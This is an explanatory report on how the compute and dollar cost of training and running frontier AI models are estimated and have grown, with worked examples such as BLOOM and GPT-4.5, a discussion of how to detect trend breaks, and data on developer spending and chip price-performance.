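# Trends in the cost of training and running frontier AI models, and how to detect a break in them

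## What counts as cost and what counts as a trend break

Developers build an AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two stages. In training, thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts text and performs tasks well. In inference, also called serving, chips run the finished model to answer users. Both stages take hardware, electricity and money, and the amounts have grown very fast. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1× per year as the growth since 2010 in the computation behind the most notable models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research institute that keeps public databases of models, chips and data centers, gives 5× per year since 2020 for frontier language models. (A frontier model is one among the most compute-intensive or most capable at its release. Studies draw that line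 in different places: some follow the top five models by compute, some the top ten, and the choice affects the answer.)

Growth this steady is easy to extrapolate. Anyone checking whether the trend still holds has to decide which cost it covers and what kind of departure from it would count as a break.

### The quantities that people call "cost"

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. By convention, they count only the final training run, which produces the released model. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP.

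The dollar cost of that same run depends on whether one treats the developer as owning or renting the chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) mainly uses the amortized cost, which treats the developer as an owner. This method multiplies the hours the chips worked by a depreciated hardware cost, then adds 23% for the network that connects the chips, plus the cost of electricity. Pricing every chip-hour at the going cloud rental rate is simpler but further from what the developer actually paid.

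A developer's total compute bill is much larger than either figure, because the final run follows many experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's research and development compute for 2024 at 5 billion dollars, of which roughly a tenth went to the final runs of released models. The 5 billion is uncertain because it includes Epoch AI's guess at how many years OpenAI had spread its research expenses over, and because the underlying documents projected the last quarter of the year. At two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23% and 12% of research and development compute spending. Serving users cost OpenAI another 1.8 billion dollars in 2024, according to press reports that Epoch AI drew on. Two estimates of "what it costs to train a frontier model"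 can therefore differ by a factor of ten if one counts only the final run and the other counts all research and development compute.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the price of a chip at tens of thousands of dollars. Epoch AI warns users of its chip sales data that this leaves out the servers, the networking and the building. Its *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion up front. For trends, the price of a chip matters less than price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. A chip that costs twice as much and runs four times as fast provides twice the speed per dollar.

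People mix up power and energy when discussing electricity use. Power, in watts, is the rate at which a cluster of chips draws energy, while energy, in watt-hours, is the total over a period. A cluster that draws 100 megawatts for 90 days uses 216 gigawatt-hours. Some large totals are calculated from the chips' rated power, not metered. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calculates its figure of over 10 gigawatts this way, and excludes the additional power used by servers and buildings.

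Customers pay a price per token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. This price includes the provider's margin, so a price war can lower it while the provider's own costs stay the same. The cost of completing a task is the price per token times the number of tokens the task takes, which varies enormously. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agentic coding, where a model works through a programming job step by step and rereads its accumulated notes at each step, took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code. Historical token counts are also unreliable. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tried to build a price index per completed task but could not determine whether prices had risen or fallen, largely because two thirds of its observations relied on token counts measured after the dates they represented.

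### Rising and falling in the same year

In December 2025, ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a set of visual puzzles for AI systems, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task (in a note that the programmer Simon Willison quotes). A year earlier, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model had scored 88% at an estimated $4,500 per task. The cost per task had fallen by a factor of about 390, for a slightly better score. Meanwhile, OpenAI's total spending on compute was growing roughly 3× a year, according to a trend estimate from Epoch AI.

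One pair of models on one set of puzzles is weak evidence of how fast prices fall in general, and the starting figure is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites about $3,000 per task for o3, which would make the fall nearer 260×. The paper also combines token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on tests of science, mathematics and programming. In this broader data, the price of reaching a given score fell by around 5 to 10× a year, while the price of running whichever model held the record rose by 3 to 18× a year.

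Both can be true because a new record usually takes more computation. In Gundlach and colleagues' example, the price of inference falls 10× but the next small gain in score needs 100× as much inference, so the cost of the best available result rises 10×. The rates are rough. The sample of record-setting models has seven entries on the science test and five on each of the others, and the 90% interval for the fixed-score trend in programming runs from a 32-fold annual fall to a modest rise.

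Growing usage also raises the total bill. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes usage growing faster than unit costs fall, and calls this a Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines increased total coal consumption.

### Why the charts have a log scale

If a quantity multiplies by a growth factor g each year, then after t years it has grown by a factor of g^t, and its logarithm has risen by t × log10 g. Exponential growth is therefore a straight line when the logarithm is plotted against time (a log-linear trend), and a change in the growth rate appears as a bend in that line.

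The bend is very hard to see on a linear scale. With growth of 5× a year, the last twelve months account for 80% of the chart's height, everything before about the last two years is close to zero, and the curve seems to have just taken off whenever it is drawn. A log scale also suits the errors in this field, because estimates of training compute tend to be wrong by a factor, "perhaps double or half", and a factor of two covers the same vertical distance in 2020 as in 2026.

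There are three common ways to state the same growth rate. For g = 5:

- growth factor: 5× per year;
- orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) per year: log10 g = log10 5 ≈ 0.70;
- doubling time in months: 12 ln 2 / ln g = 8.318 / 1.609 ≈ 5.2.

Epoch AI shows all three on its dashboard, and also says that training compute has grown by about 10,000× since 2020. That is 4 OOM, which takes 5.7 years at 0.70 OOM per year, so the figures agree. The same formulas work for falling prices. A price that drops 10× a year has g = 0.1, or −1 OOM per year, and halves every 3.6 months.

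Logarithms turn products into sums, which makes it easy to see where growth comes from. Epoch AI estimates that the dollar cost of training rises 3.5× a year (0.54 OOM) and the performance of AI chips per dollar rises 1.49× a year (0.17 OOM). These add up to 0.71 OOM, almost exactly the growth in compute. The match is partly luck, since the chip figure only covers 2023 onward, but a claim about any one of the three rates still constrains the other two.

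When a forecaster says that growth "halves", they normally mean the growth of the logarithm. Halving growth from 0.70 to 0.35 OOM per year reduces the annual growth factor from 5 to 2.24 (the square root of 5), not 2.5. Over six years, the difference between 2.24 and 2.5 compounds to a factor of nearly two.

### Kinds of break, on an invented series

Suppose the largest training run of year 0 costs $1 million and the cost quadruples every year. The first row below continues that trend, and each of the other rows departs from it in a different way. All figures are in millions of dollars.

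| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken trend | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Slope change | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
| Level shift | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
| Outlier | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Gradual curvature | 1 | 4 | 14 | 42 | 105 | 210 | 315 |

In a slope change, the growth rate changes. After year 3, the cost here only doubles each year, so the shortfall against the old trend grows from 2× in year 4 to 8× by year 6. In a level shift, the cost drops or jumps once and then resumes its old growth, so the shortfall stays at 2×. Both are trend breaks because the change lasts, and a series can show both at once. An outlier is a single odd observation, after which the series returns to the trend because the underlying process hasn't changed.

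Gradual curvature is harder to classify because the break doesn't happen in any one year. In the last row, the growth factor falls from 4 to 3.5, 3, 2.5, 2 and finally 1.5, and by year 6 the shortfall is 13×, larger than in any other row. A method that can only look for sudden breaks will often still report one somewhere in the middle of such a series.

In year 4, the slope change, the level shift and the outlier all have the value 128, so no statistical method could tell them apart before the year 5 value is known. These numbers have no noise, so it would take longer with real data, which scatter around their trend.

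OpenAI had increased training compute by around 100× with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5, released in 2025, used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI judged that training compute would probably return to its trend, "though perhaps not for long", and noted that data center construction had continued throughout. Compute for final training runs therefore dipped while the supply of hardware kept growing, so anyone claiming that "scaling has stopped" would have needed to specify which of the two they meant.

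### A break in the data and a change of course

A statistical break and a change in the long-run trajectory can each occur without the other. A statistical break means that two lines, or a line with a step in it, fit the existing observations better than one unbroken line does, by more than chance would explain. A change in the long-run trajectory is a change in whatever produces the observations, so claiming one also means making a claim about future years.

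Chip price-performance shows that a series can speed up or slow down for a while without a change in its long-run trend. By Epoch AI's account, it was nearly flat through mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over most new spending. Because gains arrive in spurts with each generation of chips, extending either the flat stretch or the spurt would have given a bad forecast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 gives a more extreme example. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month "according to breakpoint fits". Doubling monthly means growing 4,096× a year, so the break may be real, but no budget can grow at that rate for long.

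There can also be good reason to expect a change before the data show one. Frontier training runs have been getting longer by about 1.4× a year, and Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worth their cost. On the current trend, runs would reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If run length stopped growing and nothing made up for it, growth of 5× a year would drop to about 3.6× (5 / 1.4). Developers might well make up for it by using more chips, so the limit is a reason to watch for a slope change but not yet enough to forecast one.

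The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6× in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown within the later period, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia records sales of its next generation of chips, Rubin.

### Who needs to know

Capability forecasts depend on compute trends most directly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. In the model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead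 of 2029. Missing such a slowdown would therefore make a forecast four years too early, while predicting one that doesn't happen would make it late by a similar margin. The late forecast seems worse for anyone who has to prepare. The four-year difference holds only if compute is the bottleneck, since the model assumes there is no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems speed up AI research without more hardware.

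The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed that threshold by the end of 2028. If a regulator misses a slowdown, it will hire more staff than it needs, and if it wrongly believes there is one, it will have too few to examine all the models. Power planners have the most money at stake. If the trends in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will need 9 gigawatts of power and $200 billion of hardware, and a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. If a planner expects electricity demand to grow 2.5× a year and it grows 2× instead, over two years they will have ordered 6.25 times today's capacity when they need only 4 times. If they expect 2× and demand grows 2.5×, they will be short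 by the same amount and have to wait another two years for more.

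## Estimating the compute and dollar cost of a training run

Developers rarely publish the compute or cost of a training run, so every trend line for training costs relies on estimates for individual models. An analyst can estimate the compute from the model's design or from the chips used to train it, and then needs prices to convert it to dollars. BLOOM-176B, a language model that the research collaboration BigScience trained in 2022, has enough public detail to work through every step.

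### Compute from the model and its data

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token, with one multiplication and one addition each. This forward pass therefore takes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much arithmetic, another 4 FLOP. Together they give the standard rule:

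training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and BigScience trained it on 366 billion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (1.76×10^11) × (3.66×10^11) ≈ 3.9×10^23 FLOP.

The rule leaves out the arithmetic for comparing tokens with each other, which adds a few percent for texts of ordinary length and more for long ones. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, the rule applies to the parameters active for each token, not the total. If a model has a trillion parameters but only 100 billion are active, using the total would make the estimate ten times too high.

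### Compute from the chips

The other estimate needs no knowledge of the model at all:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of the peak speed that the chips reach in practice. They lose the rest mostly to waiting for data from memory or from other chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* lists 1,161,261 chip-hours for BLOOM on Nvidia's A100, at 150×10^12 FLOP per second per chip. The A100's peak is 312×10^12, so utilization was 48%:

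1,161,261 hours × 3,600 × (312×10^12) × 0.48 ≈ 6.3×10^23 FLOP

This is 1.6 times the estimate from parameters and tokens. Most of the gap arises because BigScience's software saved memory by discarding intermediate results of the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass. That raises the arithmetic from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token, and the total to 5.2×10^23 FLOP. Restarts and slow stretches probably account for the remaining 20%. The usual convention excludes repeated arithmetic, so 3.9×10^23 FLOP is the better figure for a trend, and the corresponding utilization is about 30%, not 48%. On a trend of 5× a year, a factor of 1.6 equals about three and a half months of growth.

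For closed models, the chips used are often the only evidence of training compute and cost. Epoch AI had more evidence about the cluster used to train GPT-4.5, OpenAI's large model of early 2025, than about the model's training compute in FLOP. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour (each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile). The geometric midpoints of these ranges give about 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. At 35% utilization, those chip-hours would produce around 2.3×10^26 FLOP.

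Multiplying the three low ends gives $130 million and multiplying the three high ends gives $1.2 billion, but the inputs are unlikely to all be off in the same direction. If their errors are independent and roughly log-normal, the 10th-to-90th percentile range for the cost is about $205 million to $750 million. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses a round $200 million in an illustration for the main part of the run, while a footnote puts the cost slightly below the $500 million of xAI's Grok 4. Any single published dollar figure for a closed model may be similarly uncertain.

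### What the run costs an owner

A developer that buys its chips still has them after the run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* therefore charges the run only for the value that the chips lose while they work on it. The paper assumes that this value falls by r = 0.14 orders of magnitude a year (about 28%), the rate at which newer chips had been offering more 32-bit computing speed per dollar. For BLOOM, the calculation goes like this:

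1. Start with the price of a chip and add the equipment around it. An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server multiplies this by 1.66 and the network between servers by another 1.23, which comes to about $30,600 per chip.
2. Depreciate this to the start of the run. The formula is: start value = purchase cost / exp(years since the chip became available × r ln 10). The paper allows 90 days from a chip's release to its delivery, so the A100 became available in August 2020. BLOOM's training began 1.58 years later, in March 2022, when each chip was worth $30,600 / exp(1.58 × 0.322) ≈ $18,400.
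3. Charge the value lost during the run, which is start value × (chip-hours / 8,760) × r ln 10. For BLOOM, $18,400 × 132.6 × 0.322 ≈ $786,000.
4. Add electricity. With 0.8 kilowatts of rated power per chip (including its share of the server), an average draw of 75% of that, 25% on top for cooling and power distribution, and an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill is about $70,000.

The reconstructed total is $856,000. This is consistent with *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, which gives $0.8 million in one sentence and $900,000 a few lines later.

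The formula in step 3 is a linear approximation to exponential decay. For a run lasting a year, it gives a cost of 32% of the starting value, compared with 28% from the exact formula, and the difference is smaller for shorter runs. The paper uses the approximation because analysts can estimate chip-hours far more often than they can find both the number of chips and the length of the run. The depreciation rate, r, also has little effect on the results. Lowering it to 0.10 reduces costs by 15% on average, raising it to 0.18 adds 10%, and neither noticeably changes how fast costs grow.

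Google's own chips, called TPUs, are harder to price because Google doesn't sell them. The paper takes the geometric mean of a manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable Nvidia chip, and gets about $5,000 per chip for every TPU generation. It puts the uncertainty in cost estimates at a factor of three or four for runs on Nvidia chips and a factor of five for runs on TPUs.

On average across the models, the chips make up 44% of the amortized cost, the rest of the server 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%. Most of this breakdown follows from the multipliers in step 1. The paper assumes the network is always 19% of hardware cost and bases the server share on three price comparisons, so the breakdown wouldn't show, for example, a rise in the cost of networks relative to chips. Energy is the only part the paper estimates separately for each model.

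The amortized cost also leaves out buildings, interest on loans and the purchase of training data. Nor does it include the value chips lose while they sit idle between runs. If a cluster is in use 80% of the time, spreading its idle hours over the runs would add 25% to the hardware cost of each. Most importantly, the amortized cost is much smaller than the money a developer has to raise. The paper estimates that GPT-4's amortized cost was $40 million and that the hardware used to train it cost $800 million.

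### What the run costs a renter

The cloud cost of the same run is its chip-hours multiplied by the rental price per chip-hour. For BLOOM, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates a cloud cost of $1.99 million, or $1.71 per chip-hour, which is more than twice the amortized cost. Across all models, the cloud cost is also about twice the amortized cost. The paper uses the rates for three-year commitments even for short runs, because the quotes it obtained from cloud providers could be well below the list price.

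Only two models allow a check against what developers spent. The BLOOM project had a grant of €3 million, and the final training run used 37% of the project's energy. This suggests the run cost about $1.2 million, which is somewhat closer to the amortized estimate than to the cloud estimate. For Meta's OPT-175B, the training log records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud estimate of $1.5 million was 25% too low, and the amortized estimate of $700,000 was 65% too low. The two cases favor different methods, so they can't settle which is more accurate, but both are consistent with the paper's claimed error margins.

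When only the FLOP are known, Denain and Wu convert them like this:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 10^25 FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second takes 11.2 million chip-hours at 25% utilization, which costs about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. Utilization is the weakest part of this estimate. Denain and Wu use 15 to 35% for ordinary training but much less for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Generating those attempts uses the chips inefficiently. Their main text gives 5 to 20% for this stage, while their appendix gives 1 to 10%. At 5%, the same run would cost $112 million, so as reinforcement learning takes up more of a run, the run's dollar cost can rise faster than its FLOP count.

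Denain and Wu also draw one utilization and one price for all models in each round of their simulation, reasoning that both mostly reflect the market at the time. Errors shared by all models don't average out, even over many models. A shared error that stays the same from year to year moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope, while one that drifts over the years looks like a change in growth.

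### Experiments and staff

The most complete version of the cost model in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* covers development from the first experiments to publication. It multiplies the compute of the final run by a factor with a median of 2.2 and a 90% interval of 1.2 to 4. There is little evidence for this factor. Smaller versions of GPT-3 add at least 14% to the compute of the full-size model, OPT-175B's developers put the total cost at roughly twice that of the main run, and the smaller BLOOM models used about 63% of that project's compute.

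Staff cost is the number of contributors multiplied by the share of their time spent on the model, their annual pay and the years of work. The paper's medians are 20% of full time and $330,000 a year including equity. GPT-4 had 284 listed contributors, so its staff cost would be about $19 million for each year of work. The paper applies this method only to GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. For these four models, staff made up 29 to 49% of the total cost, computing hardware 47 to 64% and energy 2 to 6%. The 49% is for Gemini Ultra, which listed 941 contributors, and the paper says this is probably too high.

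### How fast the dollar cost has grown

To measure the trend, the paper started with 276 large-scale models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and kept the 41 that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out. A log-linear fit to these 41 gives growth of 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9 in the current version of the paper. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) presents the same study on Epoch AI's website, with 45 models and a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Widening the paper's 90% interval to 95% would give about 1.9 to 3.1, so the two results hardly differ.

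Using cloud prices doubles the estimated costs but barely changes their growth rate, which becomes 2.5× a year. Excluding models trained on TPUs has a larger effect, raising growth to 3.0× a year (2.9× in the paper's text), and the difference is statistically significant. The 2.4× estimate therefore depends partly on the guess that a TPU costs Google $5,000.

Epoch AI's dashboard now gives 3.5× a year since 2020. If costs grew at that rate for six years they would end up almost ten times higher than at 2.4×, so it matters which figure a forecast uses. The starting date probably explains part of the difference. In Epoch AI's cost table, two versions of DeepMind's Go-playing system cost $500,000 and $600,000 in 2017, and no later model cost as much until the end of 2019. Expensive early entries like these flatten a line that starts in 2016, and a line that starts in 2020 leaves them out. These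 are some of the largest runs in the table:

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Amortized cost (2023 dollars) | Dollars per 10^18 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1×10^23 | $2 million | 6.5 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5×10^24 | $3 million | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | $40 million | 1.9 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0×10^25 | $30 million | 0.6 |
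| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | $50 million | 1.3 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 | $500 million | 1.0 |

The dollar cost of a training run grew 2.9× a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4 and 3.0× a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, both between 2.4× and 3.5×. Endpoints are a poor way to measure a trend, but these give no sign that cost growth had slowed by 2025.

The last column is a quick check for bad entries. The two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, are cheap for their time because of the low TPU cost. FLAN, another Google model in the same table, cost $0.10 per 10^18 FLOP in 2021, about a twelfth of PaLM's figure. FLAN was adapted from an existing model, so its compute figure may include the original training while its cost figure doesn't.

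### The compute trend and two possible departures from it

Estimates of compute growth agree more closely than estimates of cost growth. In 2022, Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models had grown about 4× a year since 2010. Its 2024 update found growth of 4 to 5× a year for notable models, frontier models, top language models and the top models of leading companies. The dashboard estimate for frontier language models since 2020 is 5× a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6×. Calculating the growth rate from GPT-3 and Grok 4 alone would give 4.2× a year.

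Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs may have slowed around 2018. OpenAI calculated that year that this compute had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, or growing about 11.5× a year. Its series ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, at roughly 1.6×10^23 FLOP. GPT-3 used only about twice as much two and a half years later, so on these figures growth nearly stopped before resuming at a slower rate.

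However, Epoch AI's table currently lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5×10^20 FLOP, about 250 times less. If that figure is right, the largest training run by the end of 2017 was Google's translation system GNMT, at 6.6×10^21 FLOP, and compute then rose 47-fold by GPT-3 with no sign of a slowdown. The lower figure looks doubtful because the table also gives AlphaGo Zero a cost of $600,000, the same as for DeepMind's later language model Gopher, which used nearly a thousand times as much compute. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, and perhaps the lower figure excludes the compute used to play those games. A break that depends this heavily on one system is weak evidence of a change across the industry, and even weaker evidence of a change in language models.

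The more recent possible break in the trend is the drop in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that another hundredfold increase between generations would have put GPT-5 at around 10^27 FLOP.

Epoch AI attributes the dip to a shift between two stages of the final run. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training, which makes the model useful for particular tasks. Around September 2024, new reinforcement learning methods made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. If a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, tripling pre-training costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs only another $4 million. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the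 new methods could match the performance of a $202 million run with the old methods using $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but the experiments would have taken more time and compute than it could spare, and suitable training problems were scarce. Anthropic's models were also beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. Epoch AI inferred this from outside the company, but the explanation fits the timing well.

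If the explanation is right, the saving can't last. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing 10× every four months, and at that rate it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to parity in eight months. At parity, tripling post-training doubles the cost of the whole run. This is why Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, though it said a shortage of text or of problems to train on could limit GPT-6's compute.

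GPT-5 was also less exceptional than it seemed. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than 3 times GPT-4's compute, or growth of less than 1.6× a year. The 5× trend held because it tracks the models with the most compute, and some of these, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly outperform competitors' best models. An analyst would therefore find a marked slowdown in those years if they defined the frontier by capability, but not if they defined it by compute.

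Public estimates from 2026 don't show whether the dip lasted. The newest model in Epoch AI's cost table is Grok 4, from July 2025, and Epoch's summary of key findings still describes it as the largest known run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models have been limited since early 2025. If the compute used in the largest known run had kept growing 5× a year from Grok 4, it would have reached about 4×10^27 FLOP by November 2026. No known run is near that size, which could mean that growth stopped or that developers stopped disclosing enough to tell.

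The hardware for a return to the trend existed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, four times as much as a year before. At 35% utilization, all of it could produce about 5×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, and a tenth of it could match Grok 4's training compute in that time. OpenAI could therefore have done a larger run, but its capacity alone isn't evidence that it did.

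### What the final run leaves out

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only a tenth of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. This doesn't contradict the multiplier of 2.2 in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, which covers work towards one model, whereas the $5 billion includes basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The two figures also come from different years, but they don't show that the share spent on final runs has collapsed, because they cover different kinds of work.

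The same kind of estimate for smaller developers can depend on a single guess. In Denain and Wu's figures for MiniMax, one video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the training compute, but they could only estimate its training cost as between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share of final runs drops from 23% to 12%.

Reinforcement learning is part of the final run but is easy to overlook. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens covers it only if the token count includes the tokens the model generates in its own attempts, and developers rarely publish that count. Epoch AI assumed a range of 1 to 30% of the base model's compute for the training that turned GPT-4o and its smaller version into OpenAI's first reasoning models.

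When a model trains on synthetic data, meaning text generated by another model, an estimate of its training compute may or may not include the compute used to generate that text. Suppose a model with a trillion active parameters generates a trillion tokens, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and a model with 100 billion parameters trains on them. Generating the text takes 2×10^24 FLOP and training on it takes 6×10^23. Counting only the training would omit more than three quarters of the total, but if several models train on the same text, including all of the generation compute in each estimate would count it more than once.

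Total spending avoids these questions by including everything, though it also includes the cost of serving users:

| Developer and period | All compute | Research and development part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $5 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $16 billion | about $9 billion (projected) |
| OpenAI, 2026 (planned) | $50 billion | not public |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | at least $1.20 billion |
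| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at least $5.93 billion |

The Anthropic totals come from the prospectus for its planned IPO. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated the split by subtracting from them the cost of serving customers and the most that free access could have cost. The remainder includes Anthropic's own everyday use of its Claude models, so in that respect it's an upper estimate of pure research and training. By this measure, research and development compute grew nearly 5× in a year, while the cost of serving customers grew 2.3×.

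Anthropic's spending in the second quarter of 2026 was four times that of a year earlier, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Epoch AI reports that spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It estimates that spending is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× a year at OpenAI.

OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run of its main model probably shrank with GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

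The two developers' totals aren't fully comparable. Both also sell access to their models through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales, whereas OpenAI did not before 2026. Epoch AI estimates that including this compute would add around 25% to OpenAI's total. The change in who pays could also distort OpenAI's own series. If the planned $50 billion for 2026 covers such compute and the $16 billion for 2025 doesn't, the comparable figure for 2025 is closer to $20 billion, and growth is 2.5× instead of 3.1×.

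## Tracking chip prices and the supply of computing power

To convert developers' spending into computing power, analysts need a figure for price-performance, which they measure in two ways. In the launch-price method, they divide the speed of each type of chip by its launch price and fit a trend across release dates, counting each type once regardless of sales. This shows how much computing power a dollar could buy. In the spending-weighted method, they divide the combined speed of all chips sold in a quarter by the total buyers paid for them, which shows how much computing power buyers got per dollar on average.

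### Price-performance at launch prices

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 102 GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI) released between 2007 and 2025. It reports that chip speed doubled every 1.43 years for calculations with 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years for 32-bit numbers. Chips work faster on numbers stored in fewer bits, but the results are less precise.

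Both figures are for speed alone. Launch prices rose 14.8% a year, so speed per dollar grew more slowly, by 40.8% a year at 16 bits (doubling every 2.0 years) and 31.3% at 32 bits (doubling every 2.5 years). Anyone who mistook the 1.43-year doubling time for a price-performance figure would predict an 11-fold gain over five years, while the 16-bit trend in speed per dollar gives 5.5-fold.

The prices are the weakest part of this data. Nvidia rarely publishes an official price for its best chips, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of the per-dollar analysis. The method also gives a chip that hardly anyone bought the same weight as a bestseller. The results also depend on which chips are included. Earlier Epoch AI studies, which the paper uses for comparison, covered 170 devices of many kinds and found a rate of 30% a year.

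### Price-performance weighted by spending

Epoch AI uses this formula for each quarter Q:

performance per dollar in Q = Σ (performance of chip i × units of chip i sold in Q) / Σ (price of chip i × units of chip i sold in Q)

Performance here is the peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. Dividing total performance by total spending gives the same result as averaging each chip's performance per dollar, weighted by its share of spending. For the last quarter of 2025, the calculation goes like this:

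| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100/H200 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.6 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | 15.51 | 27.3 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | 32.03 | 74.6 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.34 | 5.9 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 1.63 | 9.6 |
| Other | 2.42 | 9.00 | 21.8 |
| All chips | 139.8 / 60.12 = 2.32 | 60.12 | 139.8 |

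The same calculation for the first quarter of 2023 gives 0.92. A log-linear fit to all twelve quarters gives growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI's figure was 37% a year, which is just inside that interval, so the higher figure isn't good evidence that chips have started improving faster. The difference still matters for forecasts, since over five years 49% compounds to 7.3× and 37% to 4.8×.

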